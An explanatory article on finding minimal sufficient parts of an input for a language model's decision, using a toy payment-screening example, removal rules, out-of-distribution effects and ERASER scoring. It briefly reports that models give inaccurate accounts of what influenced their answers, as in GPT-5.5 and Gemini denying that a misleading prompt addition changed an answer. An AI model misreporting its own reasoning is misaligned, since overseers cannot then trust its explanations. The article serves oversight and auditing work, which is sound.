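# Finding the Minimal Parts of an Input That Are Sufficient for a Language Model's Decision

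## What it means for part of an input to be sufficient

A language model maps an input, usually a text, to an output. The output is often a decision, such as whether a message is spam, whether an applicant gets a loan, or whether a software agent may send a file. The input can be a sentence or several hundred pages, and anyone checking the decision will want to know which part of the input mattered. In research on explaining models, a *rationale* is a subset of the input offered as the explanation of a decision.

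A rationale is *sufficient* if the model makes the same decision when run again on the rationale alone. To test this, the tester divides the input into *units*, such as words, sentences, documents or the fields of a form, each of which is kept or removed whole. The tester also chooses a *removal rule*, such as deleting a unit, masking it or replacing it with other text. The test also needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same decision, which is trivial to set for a yes-or-no label but much harder for a paragraph of prose. A *sufficient set* is a set of units that preserves the decision when the tester keeps it and removes the rest under a stated removal rule.

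### A payment flagged for review

Suppose a company has a model screen its outgoing payments and flag the doubtful ones for review. The model's instructions stay fixed. Four sentences describe the payment, and a tester can delete any of them:

- A: There is no purchase order for this payment.
- B: The supplier registered last week.
- C: The supplier's bank account is in another country.
- D: The finance director has approved the payment.

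The invented model behaves as if sentence A were worth 3 points, B and C 1.5 each, and D −2, though no real language model contains such a simple formula. The probability of a flag is the logistic function of the total points minus 2, or 1 / (1 + e^−(points − 2)). The model flags the payment when this probability is at least 0.5, which happens at 2 points or more. All four sentences together total 4 points, which gives a probability of 0.88, so the model flags the payment. Four sentences have sixteen subsets, few enough to test them all.

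| Sentences kept | Points | Probability of a flag | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.12 | no |
| A | 3 | 0.73 | yes |
| B | 1.5 | 0.38 | no |
| C | 1.5 | 0.38 | no |
| D | −2 | 0.02 | no |
| A, B | 4.5 | 0.92 | yes |
| A, C | 4.5 | 0.92 | yes |
| A, D | 1 | 0.27 | no |
| B, C | 3 | 0.73 | yes |
| B, D | −0.5 | 0.08 | no |
| C, D | −0.5 | 0.08 | no |
| A, B, C | 6 | 0.98 | yes |
| A, B, D | 2.5 | 0.62 | yes |
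| A, C, D | 2.5 | 0.62 | yes |
| B, C, D | 1 | 0.27 | no |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 0.88 | yes |

### Minimal, smallest, necessary

Eight of the sixteen subsets are sufficient, including the full input, which is always sufficient and explains nothing. The interesting ones are {A} and {B, C}, which each give a probability of 0.73. Removing any sentence from either set makes it insufficient, since the probability is 0.12 with no sentences and only 0.38 with B or C alone. They are *minimal sufficient sets*, meaning sufficient sets with no sufficient proper subset. The other six sufficient subsets all contain A and at least one sentence they don't need.

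A minimal set may not be the smallest sufficient set, as {B, C} is minimal but twice the size of {A}. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher, et al., 2026) calls a set like {B, C} "subset-minimal" and a smallest one "cardinally-minimal"; the smallest sets are usually more informative but take far more computation to find. Most search methods guarantee something weaker than either, a *1-minimal set*, from which no single unit can be removed without losing the decision. In the payment example every 1-minimal set is also minimal, but in other cases it may not be, because removing two units together can preserve a decision that removing either one alone would lose.

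A sufficient set can stop being sufficient when more of the input is restored. The model flags the payment when given {A}, but not when given {A, D}. Part of the literature avoids this by using a stricter definition. A *prime-implicant explanation*, which formal papers also call an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason, is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other units take. {A} does not qualify, because adding sentence D, the director's approval, reverses the decision.

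Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, give an example of the stricter kind. A system grants a loan only to applicants who have a job and who are either male or own property. Alice, who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre, is rejected. "Not male and not an owner" is a sufficient reason for the rejection because, while those two facts stay fixed, changing her job or address cannot change the outcome. Changing only her gender would lead to an acceptance, so "not male" describes what would have made a difference, which is separate from what is sufficient.

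That second question is about *necessity*. A unit or a set is necessary if removing or changing it, with the rest left in place, changes the decision. Removing A from the full payment description lowers the probability to 0.27, so A is necessary. Removing B or C alone lowers it only to 0.62, so neither is necessary by itself, although together they form a minimal sufficient set. If both are removed, the payment is no longer flagged. A is necessary only because the description includes D, the director's approval. If D is removed first, B and C are enough for the payment to be flagged without A.

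Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, complained that work on explainable AI applied the notions of necessity and sufficiency inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the same mistake in research on the internal components of models. An experiment shows that intervening on one set of components is enough to change a behaviour, and researchers then call that set "the" mechanism, although intervening on another set might have worked as well.

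The payment example also contains two separate sets that would each have been enough, a situation known as *overdetermination*. Several explanations for one decision are common even in tiny systems. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, built a toy admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features and listed every explanation of every decision, much as the table above does. The classifier admits an applicant who has work experience and good grades, passed the entrance exam and has not applied before. This decision has three prime-implicant explanations. One consists of work experience and good grades, and the other two contain three features each.

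### What an overseer hopes to learn

An *overseer* is a person or system that must judge, approve or investigate a model's decisions. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) describe what an overseer wants from an audit log. When a security policy blocks an AI agent's attempted action, the log should "name the facts that forced the decision and nothing more". An auditor who learns that the missing purchase order was enough to get a payment flagged has one fact to check. If a recent registration and a foreign bank account were enough, the auditor may want to question whoever set up the screening, since many honest new suppliers fit that description.

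Real models have produced the second kind of surprise. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for short rules that nearly always determine a model's prediction, and applied the method to a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be re-arrested. One rule for predicting re-arrest covered unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. They concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. In a user study, such rules also let people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately, and with less effort, than explanations that give each feature a weight. This is perhaps the best evidence that short sufficient sets are useful to readers, though the models in the study were much smaller than current language models.

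Finding an exact minimal set can be difficult. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote a policy of nine rules over ten features of a request. This allows 124,416 different requests, few enough for a computer to find every minimal sufficient reason for every decision. There was more than one such reason for 52% of the requests, though the team had written the rules to overlap. They then gave language models one request and the decision on it, but not the policy. The models had thirty turns to try altered requests or ask whether a candidate set was sufficient.

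Claude Haiku 4.5 named an exact minimal set in 58% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Flash-Lite's answers were sufficient 94% of the time, but they often included unnecessary facts. Adding one sentence that told the model to drop any fact whose removal keeps the decision raised Haiku's rate to 75% and Flash-Lite's to 43%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50%, mostly because answers in the wrong format caused 55 of its 120 attempts to end with nothing submitted.

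An overseer can ask a model which parts of an input mattered, but the answer isn't reliable enough to use unchecked. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models how edits to a prompt would change their answers, or which component of a prompt would matter most if removed, and then made the changes. The models did better than a simple baseline, but not by enough to rely on. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem correctly, answering 623. A short misleading addition to the prompt changed the answer to 622 in nine out of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini, yet both models, when asked, said the addition would not change the answer. Training improved such reports, but Zeng and colleagues still advise checking them against actual reruns before acting on them, and a sufficiency test is one such rerun.

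The test also has an advantage over a reader's judgement. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

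Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people also cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Most readers would accept "new supplier, foreign bank account" as grounds for a flag, but their agreement is not evidence about the model. Rerunning the model on those two sentences provides some evidence, because it shows that they could produce the flag, but it does not show that they did so when A was also present.

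### Finding a rationale afterwards, or selecting it first

Everything so far assumes that a tester probes a finished model that reads the full input. Explanations found this way are *post-hoc*. The alternative is to build a system that must choose its rationale before it predicts.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) uses two neural networks to find a part of a text that is sufficient for a prediction. The generator reads the whole text and selects some of the words, and the encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. If a beer review gives five stars for appearance, the generator should select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and leave out the remarks about aroma. The training data does not mark which words to select. The two networks train together on a single loss, which adds the prediction error, a penalty for each selected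 word, and a penalty for each break between selected and unselected words. The penalty for breaks favours a few phrases over scattered words. On reviews in which people had labelled the sentences by topic, the best version selected 14% of the text for appearance, and about 96% of the selected words were in sentences about appearance.

That 96% measures agreement with people, and so plausibility. The case for faithfulness rests on the design, since the encoder cannot have used words it never received. For this reason, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, regard such systems as inherently faithful, provided the two networks are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test like any other. Their caution has some merit, because the generator has read the whole input, including what it left out, and the selected words do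 not explain why it selected them. A payment screener built this way might pass on only sentence A and leave out the director's approval, without anyone being able to see why.

Training is also awkward, because the generator needs the predictor's guidance to learn which words matter, while the predictor can learn the task only from the words the generator gives it. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma. Only whoever builds the system can use this approach, so an overseer who receives a finished language model has to use a post-hoc method.

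### From beer reviews to long contexts

Several post-hoc versions of the idea appeared close together. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for sets that preserve the prediction with high probability when random substitutes replace the other words. For their sentiment model, "not" and "bad" together almost guaranteed a positive label. Shih and colleagues required sets that guarantee the prediction, and described Ribeiro's rules as a probabilistic extension of their own prime-implicant explanations. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, masked the rest of the input and looked for several minimal sets with no features in common, continuing until what remained could no longer produce the decision. They preferred sufficient sets to small parts whose removal breaks the decision, because such a part still depends on the rest of the input for its effect and can be hard to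 interpret. In the payment example, their search would return {A} and stop, because B, C and D together reach only 0.27. It would miss {B, C} because the director's approval is still in the text. ERASER then gathered seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages, and proposed scores for how well a rationale supports the prediction on its own and how much the model's confidence in that prediction falls when the rationale is removed.

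Defining sufficiency took a further step for language models that write free text, because they output a sequence of words instead of a label. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa and Blei, 2021) defines the best rationale for a prediction as the smallest subset of the preceding text that would lead the model to predict the same output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces *context attribution*, the problem of finding which parts of the material supplied to a language model led it to write a particular statement. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary citation, which identifies sources that support a statement. If a model misinterprets a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence caused the statement but does not support it.

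They find causes by *context ablation*, which means rerunning the model with parts of its context removed. According to *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), much of the later work has focused on estimating, with little compute, the effect of removing each passage alone. This tests whether each passage is necessary, but removing passages one at a time makes it easy to underrate a pair like B and C, each of which becomes necessary once the other is removed.

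## Choosing the decision, the units and the way the rest is removed

The table of sixteen payment descriptions depends on three choices: a threshold of 0.5 for a flag, whole sentences as units, and deletion as the removal rule. Changing any of them can alter the list of sufficient sets, even with the same model and payment.

### When two outputs count as the same decision

For a model that outputs a label, the usual rule is that the top label must stay the same. A stricter rule can also require a minimum probability for that label. If the probability of a flag must be at least 0.8, {A} and {B, C} both fail because each reaches only 0.73, and the minimal sufficient sets become {A, B} and {A, C}. A company that reviews every flagged payment needs only the first rule, while one that sends payments above 0.8 straight to its fraud investigators needs the stricter one.

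For free text, the tester can measure the likelihood of the exact original response. The tester feeds that response back to the model along with the reduced input and records the probability the model gives to each successive word. This takes a single pass and needs no judgement about meaning, but the probability of any long response is tiny. A hundred words at 0.9 each give 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so testers usually compare the logarithm of the probability with that for the full input. A reduced input also scores poorly if it leads the model to make the same point in other words.

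Another option is to let the model write a new response and check whether it means the same as the original. Exact matching works for a number or a multiple-choice answer, but it fails for summaries and code, where equivalent answers rarely look identical. A second language model can judge whether two responses agree, but this takes more computation, and its mistakes will look like changes in the decision. Restricting the output in advance is often easier. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), which compares the factors that models cite with the factors that affect their outputs, uses tasks in which the model picks an advisor or gives a whole-number score. Two outputs count as the same if the advisor or score matches.

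### How many runs a verdict needs

A language model that samples its words may flag a payment on one run and let it through on the next, so its decision is better described as a rate. If the payment model samples its answer from its probabilities, it flags the full description in 88% of runs and sentence A alone in 73%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own outputs, points out that identical inputs can produce different outputs across runs, and that removing a comma can change an answer.

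The tester sees only the results of some number of runs, not these percentages. Suppose a set counts as sufficient when the model flags it in more than half of all possible runs, and the tester judges by the majority result of three runs. The majority will be wrong 18% of the time for {A} and 32% of the time for {A, B, D}, which the model flags in 62% of all possible runs. Bringing the error below 5% takes 11 runs for {A} and about 45 for {A, B, D}. *Necessary or Sufficient?* used three trials per modified input, which can be enough when a study averages over many inputs, but an auditor looking at one payment needs more.

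The standard error of a rate p measured over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Anthropic measures the effect of each prompt edit over 30 responses in CHIVE, its pipeline for investigating unexpected model behaviour. If the true rate is 73%, 30 runs give a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. That is enough to show that sentence A usually produces a flag, but not to distinguish 73% from 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the tester would need about 106 runs of each input.

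Searching for a small set makes the problem worse, because the search tries many sets and keeps those that pass, including some that pass by luck. The tester should rerun the selected set with fresh samples before reporting it. The full input also needs repeated runs, because it makes little sense to require that a subset produce a flag in 95% of runs if the full description produces one in only 88%.

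If the tester can read the model's probabilities and the decision is a single word, one run gives the rate. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the tester has to sample repeated runs even with access to the probabilities.

Each run also needs a new session, because otherwise the model can still read the original text earlier in the conversation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested chat models by having them redact the words that mattered and, for this reason, make the prediction again in a separate session.

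### What to remove, and what to leave alone

The payment description has 28 words, so using words as units gives 2^28 subsets, or about 268 million, instead of sixteen. Smaller units can give a more precise answer, but the search takes much more computation.

Removing smaller units can also introduce a false fact when the tester only meant to withhold a true one. Deleting "no" from sentence A, for example, leaves "There is purchase order for this payment", which is ungrammatical and means the opposite of the original. Tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, are riskier still because removing one can leave part of a word behind. Removing whole sentences mostly avoids the problem, although a sentence that begins "It was approved" becomes unclear if the sentence before it is removed.

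Units can also be too large. Learning that one fifty-page contract out of ten was sufficient may save an auditor some time, but most of its pages probably had no effect on the decision. For long contexts, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed MExGen, which scores parts of the context at more than one level of detail.

The fields of a form are natural units for structured data, but two fields can carry the same information. If a payment record contains both the supplier's registration date and the date of its first invoice, removing one leaves the other as evidence that the supplier is new. The tester can treat such fields as one unit.

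Some of the input usually has to stay. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) used several datasets that pair a question with a document. They never removed the question, because it defines what the model has to do with the document. *Necessary or Sufficient?* always kept the basic request and the pool of advisors. Such a test shows that a set is sufficient *together with* the fixed part. If the payment model's instructions contained a line about distrusting new suppliers, no search over the four sentences would find that line. An overseer who suspects the instructions should also treat them as units that can be removed.

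The fixed part also determines the model's default decision. With all four sentences deleted, the payment model does not flag the payment. Suppose it also does not flag a different payment, described only by sentences A and D. The smallest sufficient set for that decision is the empty set, because the model would make the same decision with both sentences deleted. Under deletion, sufficient sets therefore reveal little about why a model gave its default answer, which an overseer may want to know after the model fails to flag a fraudulent payment.

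### Ways of removing the rest

Testers use at least six kinds of removal rule. The table shows what each would do to the payment description if the tester keeps only sentence A.

| Removal rule | What the model receives | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A alone | Simple, and works with any model | The text may be oddly short or broken |
| Mask | A, with the other sentences hidden inside the model or turned into mask tokens | Preserves the length and word positions | Needs internal access, or a model that has trained with masks |
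| Placeholder | A and three copies of "[unknown]" | Works with any model and keeps the layout | The model may react to the placeholder itself |
| Average value | A and typical figures, such as the average age of a supplier | Easy for numbers | Words have no obvious average, and an average case may not exist |
| Infilled text | A and three sentences that another model predicts would fit | Reads naturally | The prediction may restore what the tester removed |
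| Substituted values | A and details from other payments | Shows how the decision holds up across realistic cases | Needs many runs and a choice of where the details come from |

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares several ways to choose substitute values. Suppose a tester is replacing a supplier's country and bank. Picking each value uniformly from all the possibilities would make tiny countries as common as large ones. Drawing each value separately, according to how often it occurs, fixes that but can pair a French supplier with a bank that only serves Brazil. Copying both values from the same past payment keeps them consistent with each other, but they may still clash with the facts the tester kept. Drawing only from past payments that share those facts avoids this. The paper favours this last approach, called sampling from the conditional distribution, but it is the hardest to carry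 out because few past payments may match. An alternative is to train a separate model for every subset of features, which would mean sixteen models for four sentences.

Infilling can put back the words that were removed. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with the phrase "hot air balloons". The paper examines a method that hides one word at a time, uses the language model BERT to predict likely replacements, and averages the classifier's output over them. When "hot" is hidden, BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The replacement is nearly always the original word, so the method gives "hot" almost no importance, whatever the classifier does with it. The score stayed near zero even after the classifier's weights were randomised. The same could happen with a payment record. If the infilling model assigns a high probability to the director's approval,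 it will often put sentence D back, and {A} will appear insufficient.

Pham and colleagues also found that the removal rule used to *evaluate* explanations can determine which method scores best. On short film reviews, the infilling method ranked last of four when the test deleted words, but first when the test replaced them using BERT. Each test favoured the method that shared its removal rule. Infilling helped when the test removed many words at once, at least on tests that retrained the classifier, so it may suit sufficiency tests better than these single-word results suggest.

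Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens on two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. The two methods that lowered accuracy least were hiding tokens from the model's attention and replacing them with a mask token. Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the attention method, and averaging over infilled text was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The researchers took a smaller drop to mean that the inputs were less unlike what the model had been trained on.

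Their preference for masks doesn't carry over to most current language models. BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in masked words, but a model such as GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word and wasn't trained to handle masks. In *ICE*, a study of how removal rules affect such tests, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found that switching GPT-2 from deletion to masks cut the measured quality of the same kind of explanation from about 60% to 13%, on a scale where random words would score 50%. They dropped masks for models of this type.

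### Inputs unlike anything in training

All these rules can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on, which researchers call *out-of-distribution* inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, the classifier changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The paper calls this kind of systematic bias *missingness bias* and measures it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on reduced and on complete inputs. Missing text could bias a payment model towards "no flag", which would make good sets look insufficient, or towards "flag", which would let almost any set pass.

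Hase and colleagues accept that the classifier really did change its answer when parts of the scan turned black, and that for a single trained model there is no ambiguity about what caused the drop in confidence. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned, from its training data, to treat a feature as evidence. The model learned nothing about such inputs from its training data, so its response depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the settings its designers chose. The explanation partly reflects these factors. Borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, they call such explanations *socially misaligned*, because they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

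Their simplest example is a BERT model fine-tuned to label single words as positive or negative. To find out how much a word matters, the tester replaces it with a mask token and measures the change in confidence. Each input is one word long, so the tester always compares it with the model's output for a lone mask. The fine-tuning data contained no lone masks, so every explanation depends on an output that the model could not have learned from that data.

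This argument is probably weaker for current language models, whose training data included many fragments, lists and redacted documents. A one-sentence payment description may not be unusual input for them. This is uncertain, though, because a model whose answer can change with a comma may also be affected by a gap in the text.

Hase and colleagues propose including reduced inputs in training. For each training example, they added a copy with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens and the same label. This doubled the batch size and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Accuracy on reduced inputs improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared. The models also became harder to explain by the usual measures, which suggests that strange inputs had been inflating the scores. Hase and colleagues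 do not guarantee that the training removes every effect of the random starting weights.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no loss of performance from a similar procedure, but the models needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data. Models without this training did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always guesses the most common label. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) goes further by training a network to produce a small sufficient set along with its prediction, in part because methods that search for such a set afterwards rely heavily on out-of-distribution inputs.

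Basu and Chakraborty object to a method that fine-tunes models before testing them, because an outside auditor usually cannot retrain the model, and a retrained model is no longer the one the company uses. The method shows how faithful the explanations would be if the model understood altered inputs, while an audit is about the model as deployed.

Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction that takes less computation than retraining and leaves the model unchanged. They fit a linear adjustment to the raw scores that the model gives each possible answer on a reduced input, so that the adjusted prediction matches the model's prediction on the full input. For a yes-or-no decision, the adjustment has only six parameters. It often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, in tests that included Llama-3.1-8B answering medical questions with some words replaced by "UNKWORDS". The method needs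 the raw scores, which some commercial models do not provide. An auditor should report a set that passes only after the adjustment as sufficient for the adjusted model.

### Trying a second removal rule

A tester who can't retrain the model or adjust its scores can still repeat the test under another removal rule. Basu and Chakraborty did this for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets covering film reviews, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked each input's tokens either by *attention*, the weight the model gives each token as it processes the text, or by *gradients*, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or used *retrieval infill*, which replaces them with tokens from other examples and leaves out replacements that would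 give away the label.

Removing 80% of a text does a lot of damage whichever words remain, so a raw score can't show whether the chosen words were special. ICE therefore compares each rationale with 50 random sets of the same size, and reports the share that it beats as its *win rate*. The score for each set is the fraction of the original signal that survives:

(score with the set kept − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

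For {A} in the payment example, this is (0.73 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12), or about 0.80.

In one of the paper's examples, a model rates the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and the rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the tester deletes the other words, the score is 0.72 and the rationale beats 92% of the random sets. With retrieval infill, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score falls to 0.61 and the rationale beats only 68% of the random sets. The rationale looks much less clearly faithful in the second test, although only the surrounding words changed.

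The differences could be much larger. For Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attention-based rationales had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under retrieval infill. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two rules agreed almost exactly, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Of the 28 combinations of model and dataset for attention, five crossed the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence when the rule changed. Neither rule was consistently stricter. On long film reviews, retrieval infill usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a very strange text.

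In 18 of the 56 English configurations tested with deletion, the win rate was below 50%, meaning the rationale did worse than random words. Basu and Chakraborty call these results *anti-faithful*. Fourteen of them came from gradients, which often gave the most importance to minor words at the start of a sentence. Three of the 18 were within 1.5 points of 50% and are better described as no different from chance, but others were far lower, down to 29.5%.

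A high win rate does not mean that a set is sufficient, and some sufficient sets have mediocre win rates, as {B, C} does in the payment example. It preserves the flag but beats only three of the other five pairs, because {A, B} and {A, C} score higher. ICE tested rationales taken from attention and gradients, so its results don't measure how often a set found by searching for sufficiency would fail under a second removal rule. But rerunning the final set under another rule takes little compute, and a set that preserves the decision under both is much less likely to be a product of the removal rule.

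### Sufficient for which inputs?

When the removed parts are replaced with other values, the result depends on which inputs the tester considers possible. For example, two companies could use the same payment model. Sentences B and C each appear in 10% of payments at both companies, independently of everything else. The director's approval, sentence D, appears in 10% of payments at the first company and 90% at the second. The tester keeps sentence A and lets the other three appear at these rates. The model fails to flag the payment only if D is present and both B and C are absent. This happens 8% of the time at the first company (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 73% of the time at the second. Sentence A therefore preserves the flag in 92% of cases at the first company and 27% at the second.

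Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove that this is a general feature of sufficiency. They call an explanation sufficient if the model's outputs on the original input have the same distribution as its outputs on other inputs that fit the explanation, averaged according to how likely those inputs are. In symbols, with x as the original input, e as the explanation, x′ as another input that fits it and y as the output:

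p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x′) p(x′ | e) dx′

They prove that if the model's output can vary among the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one input distribution and insufficient under another. The explanation passes when all the likely inputs give the original output, but it fails if enough probability shifts to inputs that give a different one. Only an explanation that fixes the output completely is sufficient under every distribution. In the payment example, {A, B} fixes the label because the model flags every payment containing both sentences, with or without C and D. For any weaker explanation, a claim of sufficiency is incomplete until the tester names the distribution.

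The theorem also applies to free-text explanations, such as a model's written reasoning or a justification it gives afterwards. These don't select any part of the input, so the tester can't keep one part and remove the rest. The tester instead has to consider other inputs for which the model could have given the same explanation. No dataset lists these inputs, so Nguyen and colleagues have the model write them. They first run the model on the task and ask it to explain its output. They then give it the explanation, ask for alternative inputs that would fit, and run the original task on those. Their score, *SCSuff* (short for self-consistent sufficiency), measures the difference between the two distributions of outputs.

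Suppose the payment model's explanation for its flag is that the supplier is new and has a foreign bank account. When prompted for other payments that fit this explanation, the model generates examples that all have purchase orders, half of them with the director's approval. The model's probability of flagging these payments is 0.73 without the approval and 0.27 with it, for an average of 0.50. The probability for the original payment was 0.88, so the explanation left out the missing purchase order, which mattered.

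Nguyen and colleagues found that language models' explanations are generally insufficient by this measure. They call the test a favourable setting, which seems right because the model itself is used to determine what its explanation implies. Larger and more accurate models did little better. The final abstract reports a weak correlation between sufficiency and both model size and accuracy, while an earlier version, *Sufficiency is Relative*, reported none.

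Where comparison was possible, SCSuff agreed with older tests that plant a specific influence in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Those tests can only detect influences that the tester thought to plant. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest SCSuff scores from the model's internal state at the last token, which might eventually let an overseer spot a poor explanation without generating alternative inputs. A low score could also occur because the model is bad at inventing inputs that fit a description. Reading a sample of the invented payments would show whether they match the explanation.

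## Scoring a candidate set with sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The result of a sufficiency test is yes or no. Much research on rationales instead measures how much the model's confidence changes, using two scores that DeYoung and colleagues defined for ERASER. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label on the full input x. Let r be the rationale, and x \ r the input without the rationale.

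sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness score = m(x) − m(x \ r)

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, meaning the model is almost as confident on the rationale alone as on the full input, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the model loses much of its confidence without the rationale. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out, both scores use the probability of the original label, even if the reduced input leads the model to a different one.

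### Scores for the payment example

| Rationale | Confidence on the rationale alone | Confidence without the rationale | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| B, C | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| A, B | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.80 |
| A, B, C | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
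| A, B, C, D | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

{A} and {B, C} share no sentences but have identical scores. Good scores indicate that the model would probably flag the payment if it saw only the rationale, and probably would not if it saw only the rest. This is true of both {A} and {B, C}, so we can't tell from the scores which of them produced the flag when the model read all four sentences. An overseer who receives only {A} and its scores would not learn that {B, C} exists.

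Another measure might break the tie. One common alternative is the share of words a tester must remove, most important first, before the decision changes. {A} would do better on it, since removing one sentence is enough. But according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), explanations that do best on this measure may have the worst sufficiency scores.

A negative sufficiency score means the model is *more* confident on the rationale alone than on the full input. {A, B} scores −0.04 because it omits the director's approval, which counts against a flag. Since lower scores are better, {A, B} is rated a better rationale than the full description, though an overseer would surely want to know about the approval. {A, B, C} has the best scores of all sixteen subsets. It contains everything in favour of the flag and nothing against it, and is far from minimal. A tester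 who picks the subset with the best scores will therefore tend to get a long, one-sided rationale.

The sufficiency score also doesn't show whether the decision stays the same. The model flags the full description with a confidence of 0.88, so a rationale can lower the confidence by up to 0.38 and still produce a flag. {A, B, D} is therefore sufficient despite its unimpressive score of 0.26. If the model had flagged another payment with a confidence of only 0.55, a drop of 0.06 would reverse the decision.

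### Papers that reverse the sign

Some papers define sufficiency so that higher is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) swaps the two terms of the subtraction. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) subtracts the loss of confidence from 1, treating any gain as zero loss. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the absolute change in confidence from 1.

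| Convention | Better when | {A} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues (ERASER) | lower | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Hsia and colleagues | higher | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Carton and colleagues | higher | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Carton and colleagues, normalised | higher | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Palacios and colleagues | higher | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The normalised version sets its zero point at the model's confidence on an empty input, as ICE does. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) uses this version in its study of rulings by the European Court of Human Rights. A sufficiency of 0.85 could therefore be very good or very bad, depending on the paper's convention. Sufficiency scores below use ERASER's sign convention unless otherwise noted.

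### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER's seven datasets range from pairs of sentences to full-length articles.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment in a clinical trial raise, lower or not affect an outcome? | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 |
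| FEVER | Do the source texts support or refute a claim? | 327 |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage correct? | 303 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another, or neither? | 16 |

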